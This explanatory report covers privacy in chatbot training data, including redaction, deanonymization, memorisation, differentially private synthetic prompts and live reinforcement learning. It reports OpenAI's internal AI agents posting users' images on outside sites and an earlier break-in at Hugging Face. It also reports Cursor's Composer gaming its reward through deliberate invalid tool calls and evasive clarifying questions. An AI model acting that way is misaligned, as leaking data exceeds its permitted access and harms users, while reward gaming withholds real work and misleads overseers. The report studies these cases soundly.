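Neither $q$ nor $D_{\text{obj}}$ appears in the companies' help pages or in the Stanford study, so the size of the bias is unknown. Usage statistics may not help, since the ChatGPT study by Chatterji and colleagues has the same gap. Developers are better placed to measure the bias. Google, for example, reserves the right to create anonymised data from Gemini chats whatever the user's settings, and could use that data to compare the subjects objectors raise with everyone else's, though some objectors would dislike this use of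 their chats too.

If the developer knew the difference, it could correct for it by drawing divorce questions from the pool more often. A large chatbot usually has enough users to supply prompts even on an underrepresented subject. Reweighting can't help with subjects that are missing altogether, and choices about individual chats may cause more of these gaps than the main setting does. Someone who is happy to share chats about recipes and spreadsheets can ask about a pregnancy or an affair in an incognito chat, or delete the conversation afterwards, so the pool includes their other chats but not the questions they most wanted to keep private.

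Chats flagged for safety review are less affected by this bias, because Anthropic can use them even when the user has opted out. That should help it build better classifiers for dangerous requests. But users, including a novelist whose murder scene sets off a classifier, have less control over flagged chats than over their other chats.

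## OpenAI's 2026 leak of user images and the limits of redaction

People who let a company train on their chats also depend on it to keep the stored copies private. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its internal training and testing systems had posted ChatGPT users' images on outside hosting sites. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* that this was the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data.

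### What the agents posted

OpenAI counted 53 instances. Most news outlets took this to mean 53 images, but The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) noted that it could also mean 53 users, some with several images each. The links weren't publicly listed, so strangers were unlikely to find the images by chance, but anyone with a link could view the image. OpenAI called this "not an appropriate use of this data". By the time OpenAI disclosed the leak, the hosting companies had removed most of the images, and OpenAI was working with them to remove the rest.

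The agents had access to the images because OpenAI trains its models partly on users' data. According to *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI removes account details before training and then runs a version of Privacy Filter, its software for removing names, contact details and account numbers. OpenAI says it can't link the images back to user accounts.

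Cutting the link between chats and users already makes it impossible to withdraw a chat. It also means OpenAI can't directly warn the people affected by the leak, as Begeek's *Des images d’utilisateurs d’OpenAI publiées sans autorisation* (2026) reported. About 53 people were left with no way of learning that their pictures had been online.

An image can identify someone even with no account attached. A selfie shows a face, and a photographed prescription may have a name on it. The public version of Privacy Filter works only on text, and it isn't clear what the internal version does with pictures. OpenAI declined to tell Reuters whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them (The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*), and it didn't say exactly which sites had hosted them (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agents leaked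 53 images from ChatGPT users*).

OpenAI said the leaks happened before it added safeguards in response to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which it had disclosed in July. The count of 53 may still rise because OpenAI expects its review of the agents' activity to take months.

### Whether the users had agreed

The Brussels Times reported that the affected users "had agreed" to let OpenAI train on their data, whereas Mills wrote that they had not opted out. Mills's wording fits OpenAI's opt-out rule better, though some of these users may have deliberately left the setting on. OpenAI presumably can't find out how many did, since it can't identify the accounts.

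Even users who had actively agreed to training had not agreed to publication, whereas WildChat's users had to accept both. OpenAI excludes business and API data from training by default, so this kind of leak mainly puts consumers at risk.

### Three routes to exposure

A training prompt can expose someone in three ways. The developer's private collection of prompts can leak, as it did here. The developer can publish the prompts, which lets anyone read them. A model trained on a prompt may also reproduce it in responses to other users.

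Better security would help only with the leak. WildChat is public by design, and a released model can repeat what it has learned even if nobody breaks into the developer's servers. Redaction (removing or masking personal details) helps in all three cases, because a phone number that the developer deletes before storing the prompt can't be exposed later. Developers therefore rely on it heavily.

### Finding names and numbers

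The simplest redaction tools look for patterns. An email address has an @ sign followed by a domain name, and a phone number has a predictable length. Some numbers, such as payment card numbers, also have a built-in check. Software doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total for a valid card number is a multiple of 10. Only about one random number in ten passes, so the check prevents most false alarms from order numbers.

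Names don't follow a pattern, and a list of first names isn't enough to tell whether "Jordan" is a colleague or a country. A named-entity recogniser, a model trained on text in which people have labelled the names, distinguishes the two using the surrounding words. Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio combines pattern rules with a recogniser of this kind. Zhao and colleagues used Presidio for WildChat and added their own rules to cover several languages.

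### Privacy Filter

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026 for anyone to use and modify. By 2025, it was already using a tool of the same name to mask personal information in training data (OpenAI, 2025).

The released model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them at a time, so it can run on a developer's own computer. Sending chat logs to another company for redaction would create another chance of a leak.

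OpenAI built it by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that labels the tokens already there. It looks for eight categories:

- names of private individuals
- their addresses
- their email addresses
- their phone numbers
- private web addresses
- private dates
- account numbers, including those of bank accounts and credit cards
- secrets, such as passwords and the keys that give software access to a service

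Each label also marks a token's position, as the beginning, inside or end of a detail, or as a detail that is one token long. With eight categories and four positions, plus a label for ordinary text, there are 33 possible labels. Labelling each token separately could produce nonsense, such as a name that begins with "Maya" and ends as a phone number. The software instead picks the most probable sequence of labels that makes sense as a whole. In its simplest form, this is

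$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_{z \in \mathcal{V}} \sum_t \log p(z_t \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the text, $z_t$ is the label of token $t$, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of label sequences that follow the rules.

OpenAI's example is a work email from Maya Chen to Jordan. The model masks both names, the phone number, the email address and the project file number. It also masks the date of a product launch, 18 September 2026, which is hardly personal information. If a user pasted in this email and asked when the launch was, the redacted prompt would not contain the answer.

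### What a score of 96% means

On a benchmark called PII-Masking-300k, 94.04% of what Privacy Filter flagged was personal information (its precision), and it found 98.04% of the personal information there was to find (its recall). The usual summary of the two is the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. This comes to 96%. After OpenAI corrected errors in the benchmark's labels, the F1 score rose to 97.43%, with a recall of 98.08%.

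These scores are high, but a prompt pool is large. If recall were the same on real chats, a pool with a million personal details would still contain about 19,000 of them after filtering. A conversation with 20 details would have about a one in three chance of keeping at least one if the model's misses were independent, which they probably aren't. OpenAI warns that performance may vary with language, script and naming conventions, so the model is likely to miss more details for some groups than for others. This is a concern for a corpus like WildChat, where a quarter of the turns are in Chinese or Russian.

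Recall may also be lower on real chats. In a test of how well the model adapts to a specialised subject, its F1 score was 54% before further training and 96% after. OpenAI says the model can miss unusual identifiers and make mistakes in short texts, and many chat messages are short. OpenAI also recommends human review for legal, medical and financial text, so a person has to read some of the material the filter is supposed to keep private.

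Developers can adjust the redaction model to catch more personal details, but it will also raise more false alarms. For a private training pool this is usually worthwhile, because a missed bank account number could hurt someone, while an unnecessary mask spoils at most one prompt among many. But masks also make prompts less realistic. Real users don't type "[PRIVATE_PERSON]" to a chatbot, and a model trained on enough of these labels might start putting them in the letters it writes. Replacing real names with invented ones avoids this problem and makes any real name the redaction model missed harder to spot among them.

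OpenAI states that Privacy Filter "is not an anonymization tool". But according to The Jerusalem Post, the company described the process it applies to users' data before training as anonymisation. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that some personal information might survive this process.

### A letter with the names removed

In another invented example, a tenant writes:

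> I'm Morag Sinclair and I rented 14 Shore Street from Ewan Reid. He's keeping my £900 deposit because of damp. I'm the only French teacher on the island and he runs the ferry office, so I don't want a fight. I moved out in March, just after the twins were born. Could you write him a friendly letter? My number is 07700 900123.

A perfect filter that removed every name and number would leave this:

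> I'm [NAME] and I rented [ADDRESS] from [NAME]. He's keeping my [AMOUNT] deposit because of damp. I'm the only French teacher on the island and he runs the ferry office, so I don't want a fight. I moved out in [DATE], just after the twins were born. Could you write him a friendly letter? My number is [PHONE].

This is stricter than Privacy Filter, which has no category for sums of money, but anyone on the island would still know who the writer and the landlord are.

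A stranger could narrow it down too. Suppose there are 50 islands with exactly one French teacher, that one teacher in 25 has had a baby in the past year, and that one birth in 65 produces twins. If these facts are independent, the expected number of teachers who fit by chance is

$$50 \times \frac{1}{25} \times \frac{1}{65} \approx 0.03.$$

The writer fits all three clues and is almost certainly the only person who does. None of the clues is unusual enough to look like an identifier by itself, and none belongs to Privacy Filter's eight categories.

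A developer could delete the mention of the twins without harming the prompt. The two jobs are harder to remove, because they explain why the tenant wants a friendly letter. A better edit would replace the jobs with a statement that she and her landlord both have public roles in a small community. *Generative Data Refinement* takes roughly this approach, using a model to rewrite text so that private content is removed and the rest is kept. But the result is no longer exactly what a user typed, and the developer has to check that the request hasn't changed.

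### What people disclosed in WildChat

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024) studied how often WildChat's users revealed personal information. The researchers sorted conversations by task and by sensitive subject, then looked for personally identifiable information (PII) in each group. PII turned up where a developer might not expect it, including in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code.

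This probably happens because people paste in whole documents. Someone who wants a letter translated includes the sender's name and address, and a programmer may leave a colleague's email address in a comment, so many of these details belong to third parties. Some will be harmless, such as the names of characters in a translated novel, which look much like the names in a letter.

The team's other main finding is that users described their sexual preferences and drug habits in detail, which software that looks for PII doesn't detect. Privacy Filter has the same gap, because its categories cover information that identifies a person but not information that might embarrass them. This is fine unless somebody can work out who wrote the message, in which case everything else in the conversation is exposed as well.

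WildChat's hashed IP addresses make users easier to identify, because a reader can combine clues from different conversations. A user might mention a job in one chat, a home town in another and an illness in a third. LMSYS-Chat-1M lacks such identifiers, so it is safer for its users in this respect.

### Identifying people from redacted text

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection redaction gives. They assumed an attacker knows a few ordinary facts about someone, such as their social activities, and wants to find that person's record in a redacted dataset and learn the rest. They ran the test on WildChat and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that describe patients. On MedQA, a commercial redaction tool from Microsoft failed to protect 74% of the information.

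The patients in exam questions aren't real, so nobody was identified. The 74% measures information rather than the share of people an attacker could find. But the result shows that a tool can remove the names it was designed to remove and still leave most of the private content recoverable by someone who knows a little about the person.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) went further by testing deanonymization on real people. Anthropic had published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals about their use of AI, including 125 with scientists. Using widely available models with web search, Li linked six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works, and in some cases to a single person. Scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish descriptions of their work under their own names, whereas a question about a stained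 carpet has no matching publication online.

But searching is getting easier for everyone else. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) matched pseudonymous online accounts to their owners' other profiles. Its best method found up to 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none. These rates don't carry over directly to WildChat, where the typical user has a single conversation and leaves far less text than a forum user.

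Published corpora such as WildChat still become riskier for their writers as identification tools improve, because the text stays the same and the publisher can't recall downloaded copies. A developer that keeps its logs private can at least run a better filter over them each year and delete those it no longer needs.

### What a trained model can repeat

Models sometimes memorise and reproduce parts of their training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared text generated by open models with the models' known training sets, and found that the models readily reproduced post-training data from both SFT and RL.

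Most earlier work relied on matching strings of text. Barbero and colleagues instead turned each text into a vector and measured how similar the meanings were. They conservatively estimated that string matching would have missed about nine tenths of the material they could extract, because trivial differences in wording lower the match score. They also trained a pretrained model on the extracted data and recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

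For a competitor who wants to copy a dataset, a mathematics problem with different numbers is nearly as useful as the original. Whether a change protects privacy depends on which details it alters. If a model tells the island teacher's story with a different phone number, it still exposes her story, though not her number. The tenfold difference is therefore a good guide to how much of a dataset's content can leak, but it overstates the risk to exact details such as account numbers. The study also doesn't show how often models reveal private details from real chats.

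The RL result is surprising because RL doesn't reward the model for predicting the prompt. Updating a model many times on the same prompts may, as a side effect, raise the probability it assigns to them.

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) compared the training stages more directly in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* and found that a model was much less likely to memorise data used for the reward model and RL than data used for direct fine-tuning. This makes sense because fine-tuning, unlike RL, pushes the model towards the exact text of an example. However, most examples memorised during fine-tuning stayed memorised after RL. A form of preference tuning related to DPO led to more memorisation than RL, presumably because it also trains on the text of given responses.

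The two studies are compatible, since Pappu and colleagues found that RL carries less risk than fine-tuning, and Barbero and colleagues found that it still carries some. For a developer with chat logs, this is another reason to discard the logged responses and use only the prompts, preferably in RL. In SFT, masking the prompts should also help, because otherwise the training loss directly rewards the model for learning users' messages word for word.

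According to OpenAI's 2025 overview, the company also removes duplicates from its pretraining data, partly so that models are less likely to learn about private individuals, and trains its models not to repeat training data or give out private information. But training a model to withhold something doesn't necessarily remove it from the weights, and people can retrain an open-weight model to withhold less. A firmer guarantee requires limiting how much any one person's data can affect the model, which is the aim of differential privacy.

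## Differentially private synthetic prompts in place of the logs

Unlike redaction, differential privacy doesn't depend on recognising which details are private. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on real chatbot prompts under differential privacy, used it to write new prompts, and trained chatbots on those instead of the real ones.

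A developer could also train the chatbot under differential privacy, which would stop it from memorising users' messages. But the annotators who write or compare responses would still read the real prompts unless synthetic ones replaced them. To show how much sensitive text annotators might see, the team used GPT-3.5 to check 12,472 prompts from a public Arena dataset whose publishers had already tried to remove conversations containing PII. It flagged more than 6,000 pieces of text as sensitive. Many were false alarms, but the team's spot checks imply that over a thousand were real.

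### What differential privacy guarantees

Let $X$ and $X'$ be two prompt pools that differ by one record, and let $M$ be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a generator. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of pools and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(X) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(X') \in S] + \delta.$$

Adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any result to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its original value, plus a tiny allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy.

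Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that the tenant's letter is in the pool. Ignoring $\delta$, the result can raise that estimate to at most 2.7% if $\varepsilon$ is 1. At the two levels Yu and colleagues used, 2.91 and 5.98, the limits are 16% and 80%. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls values below ten reasonable and values below one strong. A value with an 80% limit can be reasonable because the limit allows for an attacker who knows every other record in the pool, and real attackers usually know far less.

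The guarantee also covers anything a developer later does with the result, as long as nobody uses the real records again. The developer can generate any number of prompts, show them to annotators, train several models on them or publish them without weakening the guarantee.

### Training the generator

The real prompts were English opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M. About 200,000 remained after cleaning, and the team fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on 180,000 of them to write prompts.

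Ordinary training computes a gradient $g_i$ for each prompt, a list of changes to the weights that would help the model predict that prompt. Private training shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, adds up the gradients in a batch of $B$ prompts, and adds random noise:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

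The shortening, known as clipping, limits what one prompt can do to the model, and the noise hides most of what remains. For the weaker of their two privacy levels, Yu and colleagues set $C$ to 0.5 and $\sigma$ to 0.81, and went through the prompts ten times in batches of 4,096, or about 440 steps. One prompt could therefore push the weights in a given direction by at most $10 \times 0.5 = 5$ in total, while the noise in that direction typically added up to $0.81 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{440} \approx 8.5$. Thousands of coding questions pushing the same way would easily exceed the noise. (These figures are rough, because the team's optimiser rescales each step.)

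### Matching the real mix of requests

Private training also distorts the mix of prompts the generator writes, so the team corrected it in a second stage. They grouped the synthetic prompts into clusters by meaning, assigned each real prompt to the nearest cluster, and added noise to the counts. If $\tilde{h}_k$ is the noisy count for cluster $k$, $N$ the number of real prompts and $T$ the number of synthetic prompts wanted, the number kept from that cluster is

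$$n_k = \max\left(\left\lceil T\,\tilde{h}_k / N \right\rceil, 0\right).$$

In this invented example, a developer has 1,000 real prompts and wants about 500 synthetic ones.

| Cluster | Real prompts | Count after noise | Synthetic prompts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 600 | 593 | 297 |
| Letters | 390 | 404 | 202 |
| Threats from a neighbour | 10 | −3 | 0 |
| Garbled text | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The developer draws the prompts at random from each cluster. The two large clusters keep almost exactly their real shares, but the requests about threats disappear.

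Yu and colleagues generated a million prompts and used 1,000 clusters. The noise had a standard deviation of 10, while the clusters averaged 180 real prompts each. This stage used the real prompts once, so it raised $\varepsilon$ only from 5.94 to 5.98. It also removed junk. The cluster with the most real prompts contained Python questions, while the one with the fewest contained incoherent text.

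The team measured the match with MAUVE, a score that reaches 1 when two collections of text have the same distribution. Resampling raised the score from 0.912 to 0.975. Synthetic prompts made without any privacy protection scored 0.999, and the academic tasks in FLAN scored 0.124. Part of the increase from resampling comes from the metric itself, because this version of MAUVE groups prompts by meaning much as the resampling does. With a version based on word frequencies, the score rose less, from 0.942 to 0.961.

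### How much quality is lost

For the SFT test, GPT-3.5 answered 180,000 prompts of each kind, and the team trained a copy of LLaMA 7B on each set. GPT-4 then judged the models' responses against those of the FLAN-trained model on 800 held-out Arena prompts, and against those of an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval.

| Training prompts | $\varepsilon$ | Win rate, Arena prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval |
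|---|---|---|---|
| Real | No guarantee | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| Synthetic, resampled | 5.98 | 67.8% | 71.6% |
| Synthetic, resampled | 2.91 | 65.6% | – |
| Synthetic, not resampled | 5.94 | 62.7% | 70.2% |
| Real, with private training of the chatbot | 5.94 | 60.7% | 64.9% |
| FLAN | Not applicable | 50% | 63.9% |

At the weaker privacy level, replacing the real prompts with synthetic ones lowered scores by 1.1 points on Arena prompts and 2.6 on AlpacaEval. At the stronger level, scores on Arena prompts fell by 3.3 points. The team didn't run this test with synthetic prompts from a non-private generator, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from the privacy noise and how much from using synthetic prompts at all.

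Training the chatbot with differential privacy on real prompts worked much worse than training it on synthetic ones. Yu and colleagues suspect this is because the answers to real prompts need protection too, and they are usually much longer than the prompts. With synthetic prompts, a developer can collect answers and train on them in the ordinary way.

For RL, the team trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 300,000 prompts with an existing reward model. Synthetic prompts produced reward and win-rate curves close to those from real prompts, and FLAN prompts did worse. With both real and private synthetic prompts, the win rate eventually fell while the reward kept rising, because the model learned to exploit the reward model. This suggests that replacing real prompts with synthetic ones does little harm to RL, though the test used a small model and capped responses at 256 tokens.

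FLAN is a weak baseline, and the experiment doesn't show whether private synthetic prompts would beat Magpie's, which need no logs. Yu and colleagues also excluded much of the material that most needs protection by dropping every conversation with a redacted name or a moderation flag, which cut the pool from 780,000 prompts to 500,000. Only about 5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M is flagged, so most of the discarded prompts probably came from conversations containing names, such as letters and emails.

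### Protecting a prompt or a person

The definition of differential privacy leaves open what counts as one record. Yu and colleagues protected single prompts. If a person has $k$ prompts in the pool, applying the inequality $k$ times gives

$$\Pr[M(X) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon} \Pr[M(X_k) \in S] + \delta\left(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $X_k$ is the pool without any of that person's prompts. Someone with 50 prompts is therefore protected only at $50\varepsilon$, and the allowance grows quickly as well. With the team's $\varepsilon$ of 2.91 and $\delta$ of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, the last term passes 1 at six prompts. Since no probability exceeds 1, the inequality then promises nothing. More careful accounting can give a tighter bound, but a heavy user still gets much less protection than someone who asked one question.

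In practice, the protection can be stronger than the bound suggests. Yu and colleagues planted fake phone numbers and addresses in the training data, some of them 100 times. A generator trained without differential privacy reproduced both of the secrets planted 100 times. For a secret repeated that often, the private generators' formal $\varepsilon$ was as high as 594, yet they reproduced none of the planted secrets, even when prompted with the text leading up to them.

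Ponomareva and colleagues recommend protecting each user's data as a whole where possible. A developer can do this by keeping one prompt per person, but that would discard nearly everything that heavy users wrote. Limiting the combined effect of each person's prompts keeps more of the data, but each of a heavy user's prompts then counts for less against the noise. Yu and colleagues couldn't have tried either method, because LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers.

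Even protecting whole users doesn't fully protect the people they write about. If five relatives each ask a chatbot about the same person's illness, the information about that illness is protected only at $5\varepsilon$. A person with two accounts is also less protected, because the developer counts the accounts as two users.

### Why rare requests disappear first

Differential privacy makes it hard to tell whether any one record was in the pool, so a generator can't reliably learn a request that only one person made. The noise that hides the island teacher's circumstances also hides an unusual plea for help. Better engineering can reduce how many people must make a request before the generator learns it, but it can't reduce that number to one.

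Some subjects that seem rare may still appear often enough for the generator to learn them. Self-harm accounts for 0.05% of user turns in WildChat, and at that rate a pool of 180,000 prompts would contain 90. By the rough calculation above, 90 prompts that all pushed the weights the same way would have up to 450 units of influence against noise of 8.5. The generator could probably learn to write a typical message about self-harm. But if only two of the 90 came from teenagers hiding an injury from a sports coach, it might not learn to write unusual messages like those, which safety training also needs.

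Resampling can remove more of them. If a cluster has ten real prompts and the noise is 10, there is about a one in six chance that its count will fall below zero and the cluster will be dropped. A subject may also have no cluster, because the clusters come from the synthetic prompts. If the generator never writes about self-harm, the method will count the real messages about it under a nearby subject, perhaps relationship advice, and the developer will get more prompts about relationships.

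Yu and colleagues' results can't show how serious this is. The researchers removed flagged prompts before training the generator, and a failure on one prompt in 2,000 would barely change a win rate measured on 800 prompts.

A developer could train a separate generator on the flagged prompts. If the guarantee covers single prompts, this doesn't raise $\varepsilon$, because each prompt affects only one of the two generators. But if it covers whole users, the privacy losses from the two generators add up for anyone with prompts in both pools. The flagged pool may also be too small. WildChat's first release has about 1,300 self-harm turns, whereas Ponomareva and colleagues recommend private fine-tuning for pools of more than 10,000 records. They prefer private evolution, which doesn't train a generator, for pools of fewer than 5,000.

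### Apple's comparison on users' devices

In private evolution, a model writes a varied set of candidate texts without seeing any private data. The developer counts each private record as a vote for the candidate most like it, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the candidates with the highest noisy counts. The model then writes variations on those candidates, and the process repeats.

In April 2025, Apple described a version for email in which the private records stay on users' devices. Apple generates synthetic messages, such as an invitation to play tennis, and converts each into a vector. It sends the vectors to a small number of devices whose owners have opted in to sharing analytics. Each device compares them with a few recent emails and sends back a noisy signal about which vector is closest. Apple learns which messages are chosen most often overall, but not which one any particular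 device chose. If the tennis message is chosen often, the next round might include an invitation to play soccer.

Yu and colleagues' method protects privacy in the generator's output, but the developer still has to store the real prompts while training the generator. Apple never collects the emails, so a leak like OpenAI's couldn't expose them.

Apple uses similar noise to find popular prompts for Genmoji, its tool for making custom emoji. In a simplified version of its scheme, Apple asks 100,000 devices whether they have seen a certain phrase, and each device answers truthfully half the time and randomly says yes or no otherwise. If nobody has used the phrase, about 25,000 devices answer yes, give or take 137. Twenty people who have used it would add about ten, too few to notice, but 2,000 people would add about 1,000. Apple sets its noise so that a term becomes discoverable only when hundreds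 of people use it.

For emoji, this does little harm, since few people will miss an obscure request. Using the same threshold for chatbot prompts would hide the unusual requests that safety training needs. The email method is also limited because users' devices can choose only from the candidates Apple sends, so an email about an eviction may be counted as a vote for one about booking a holiday flat. *MAPLE* (2026) notes that private evolution works poorly when most of the private data is unlike the initial candidates.

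### Newer methods

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs*, use a generator with only 140 million parameters. They train it on public text to write about a given topic, then fine-tune it on the private records with differential privacy. A separate model, also trained on public text, sorts the private records into topics and releases a noisy count of the records in each topic. Across five kinds of text, the method did especially well when the privacy requirement was strict.

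This design should help with rare requests. The topics come from public text, so a topic can have its own category even if few users raise it. A developer can also ask the finished generator for extra prompts on that topic with no further loss of privacy. But if there were too few private records on the topic to outweigh the noise, the extra prompts will reflect how the topic appears in public text more than how users write about it.

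*DP-RFT* (2026) combines private evolution with RL. A model writes synthetic text and is rewarded according to a noisy count of the votes the text gets from private records. No person or model reads those records directly. The paper reports that this closes the quality gap between private evolution and private fine-tuning. Text on common subjects presumably gets the most votes, so the reward may favour those subjects too.

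Another approach, described in *Generating synthetic data with differentially private LLM inference* (Bie and Syed, 2025), needs no training. It gives a model many private examples in parallel and combines the model's predictions under differential privacy. Every generated token uses some of the privacy budget, which limits how much text the method can produce. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that 1,000 private examples yield about 25 synthetic ones of 200 tokens each when $\varepsilon$ is 10. That is enough for a few demonstrations in a prompt, but not for a training pool.

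*SYNAPSE* (2026) extends the idea to agents, letting organisations share what their agents have learned about using software tools. It releases noisy counts of how often the agents used each tool, along with a privately trained generator of requests. A tool gets synthetic requests only if its noisy count reaches a threshold. With the threshold at zero, about 700 of 1,602 unused tools got synthetic requests because noise had raised their counts. Raising the threshold to one standard deviation of the noise reduced that number to about 260, but a higher threshold also excludes more rarely used tools. A tool whose true count is half a standard deviation would fall below the higher threshold about 69% of the time.

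### Which methods are in use

Apple wrote in 2025 that it was using differential privacy to improve Genmoji. It was also using synthetic emails for beta software, and planned to use them soon to improve email summaries for people who had opted in.

Google uses a related method in Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) explains that large models write text that resembles phone messages without seeing any user's typing. Small models, privately trained on data that stays on users' phones, help identify the most realistic text. Google gives that text more weight when it fine-tunes Gboard's proofreading model. Google Research's *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data* says Google has also used private synthetic data for several other purposes, including a classifier for safe content.

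These uses involve narrow tasks with many similar examples, which suits differential privacy. Neither company's account describes training a general chatbot on private synthetic prompts. Yu and colleagues ran their experiment mostly at Google, using logs that were already public.

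## Training on a model's own users: live reinforcement learning and feedback loops

Private synthetic prompts come from logs that stay fixed while the generator trains, but when a company keeps retraining a model on live traffic, each version of the model affects what people type next. The clearest published account of this practice comes from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (The Information, *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*), and the editor is now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

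### Cursor's five-hour cycle

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its own coding agent, Composer, on live use. Cursor serves the current version to people who use Auto, a setting that picks a model for them. The editor records how they react to Composer's work, and Cursor converts those reactions into rewards. Each cycle uses billions of tokens of interaction to update the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. A cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

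Coding agents are usually trained in simulated programming environments. Jackson and colleagues think these imitate a computer well but a person badly, and live training removes the need to imitate the person.

The short cycle also keeps the data fully or nearly on-policy. The model that wrote a response is almost the same as the one being trained, so the user's reaction can serve directly as a reward.

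Cursor had already used this approach for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

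$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The update follows the policy gradient,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is what the model does and $R$ is the reward. This estimate is only correct for actions sampled from the current model, which is why Cursor released a new version of Tab and collected fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours.

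The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

### What improved and what went wrong

Cursor ran an A/B test of the live-trained Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions of the product. Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures also resemble the rewards used in training, so they are weak evidence that the programmers ended up with better software.

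Training also produced two unwanted behaviours. The first arose because Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Genuine attempts at difficult tasks often received negative rewards, while invalid calls received none, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

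Composer also started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer asked them, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Tab deliberately gets zero reward for making no suggestion, because unwanted suggestions are a nuisance, but a coding agent has to make edits to do its job.

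This behaviour could even improve one of the measures in the A/B test. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are easy and 20 are risky, and 95% of edits survive for the easy requests but only half for the risky ones. If Composer attempts everything, 86% of its edits survive. If it asks a question in place of every risky edit, the survival rate rises to 95%, but users get ten fewer surviving edits.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developer wants, is a bigger risk in live training but also more likely to be caught, because real users notice when their work isn't done, while a simulation just gives the model a higher score. This is plausible for obvious failures, but users' reactions were already part of the reward when Composer's questions multiplied, and they didn't stop the increase. Cursor caught the problem by monitoring how often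 Composer edited code, then changed the reward.

### When the pool depends on the model

The RL objective treats the prompt pool $D$ as fixed. For a product in use, it is more accurate to write $D_\theta$, since the model's weights affect who uses it and what they ask. If $V_\theta(x)$ is the average reward for the model's responses to prompt $x$, then

$$J(\theta) = \sum_x D_\theta(x)\,V_\theta(x), \qquad \nabla J = \sum_x D_\theta(x)\,\nabla V_\theta(x) + \sum_x V_\theta(x)\,\nabla D_\theta(x).$$

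The policy gradient in the Tab account includes only the term with $\nabla V_\theta$, which improves responses to current requests. It omits the term with $\nabla D_\theta$, which captures the model's effect on future requests.

Adding the missing part wouldn't solve the problem, because $J$ is an average over the people still using the product. Suppose a tenth of users get an average reward of 0.4 and the rest get 0.8, so the average is 0.76. If that tenth leaves, the average rises to 0.80 even though no response has improved. A developer who maximised $J$ in full would therefore reward the model for driving those users away.

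### Dissatisfied users leave

Even a small difference in how many people stay can change the pool quickly. Suppose a group starts as 10% of users and keeps 85% of its members from one round of training to the next, while the majority keeps 95%. With no newcomers, the group's share after $t$ rounds is

$$s_t = \frac{0.1 \times 0.85^t}{0.1 \times 0.85^t + 0.9 \times 0.95^t},$$

which is 6.0% after five rounds and 3.5% after ten. If every user sends the same number of prompts, the group's weight in training falls by the same proportion.

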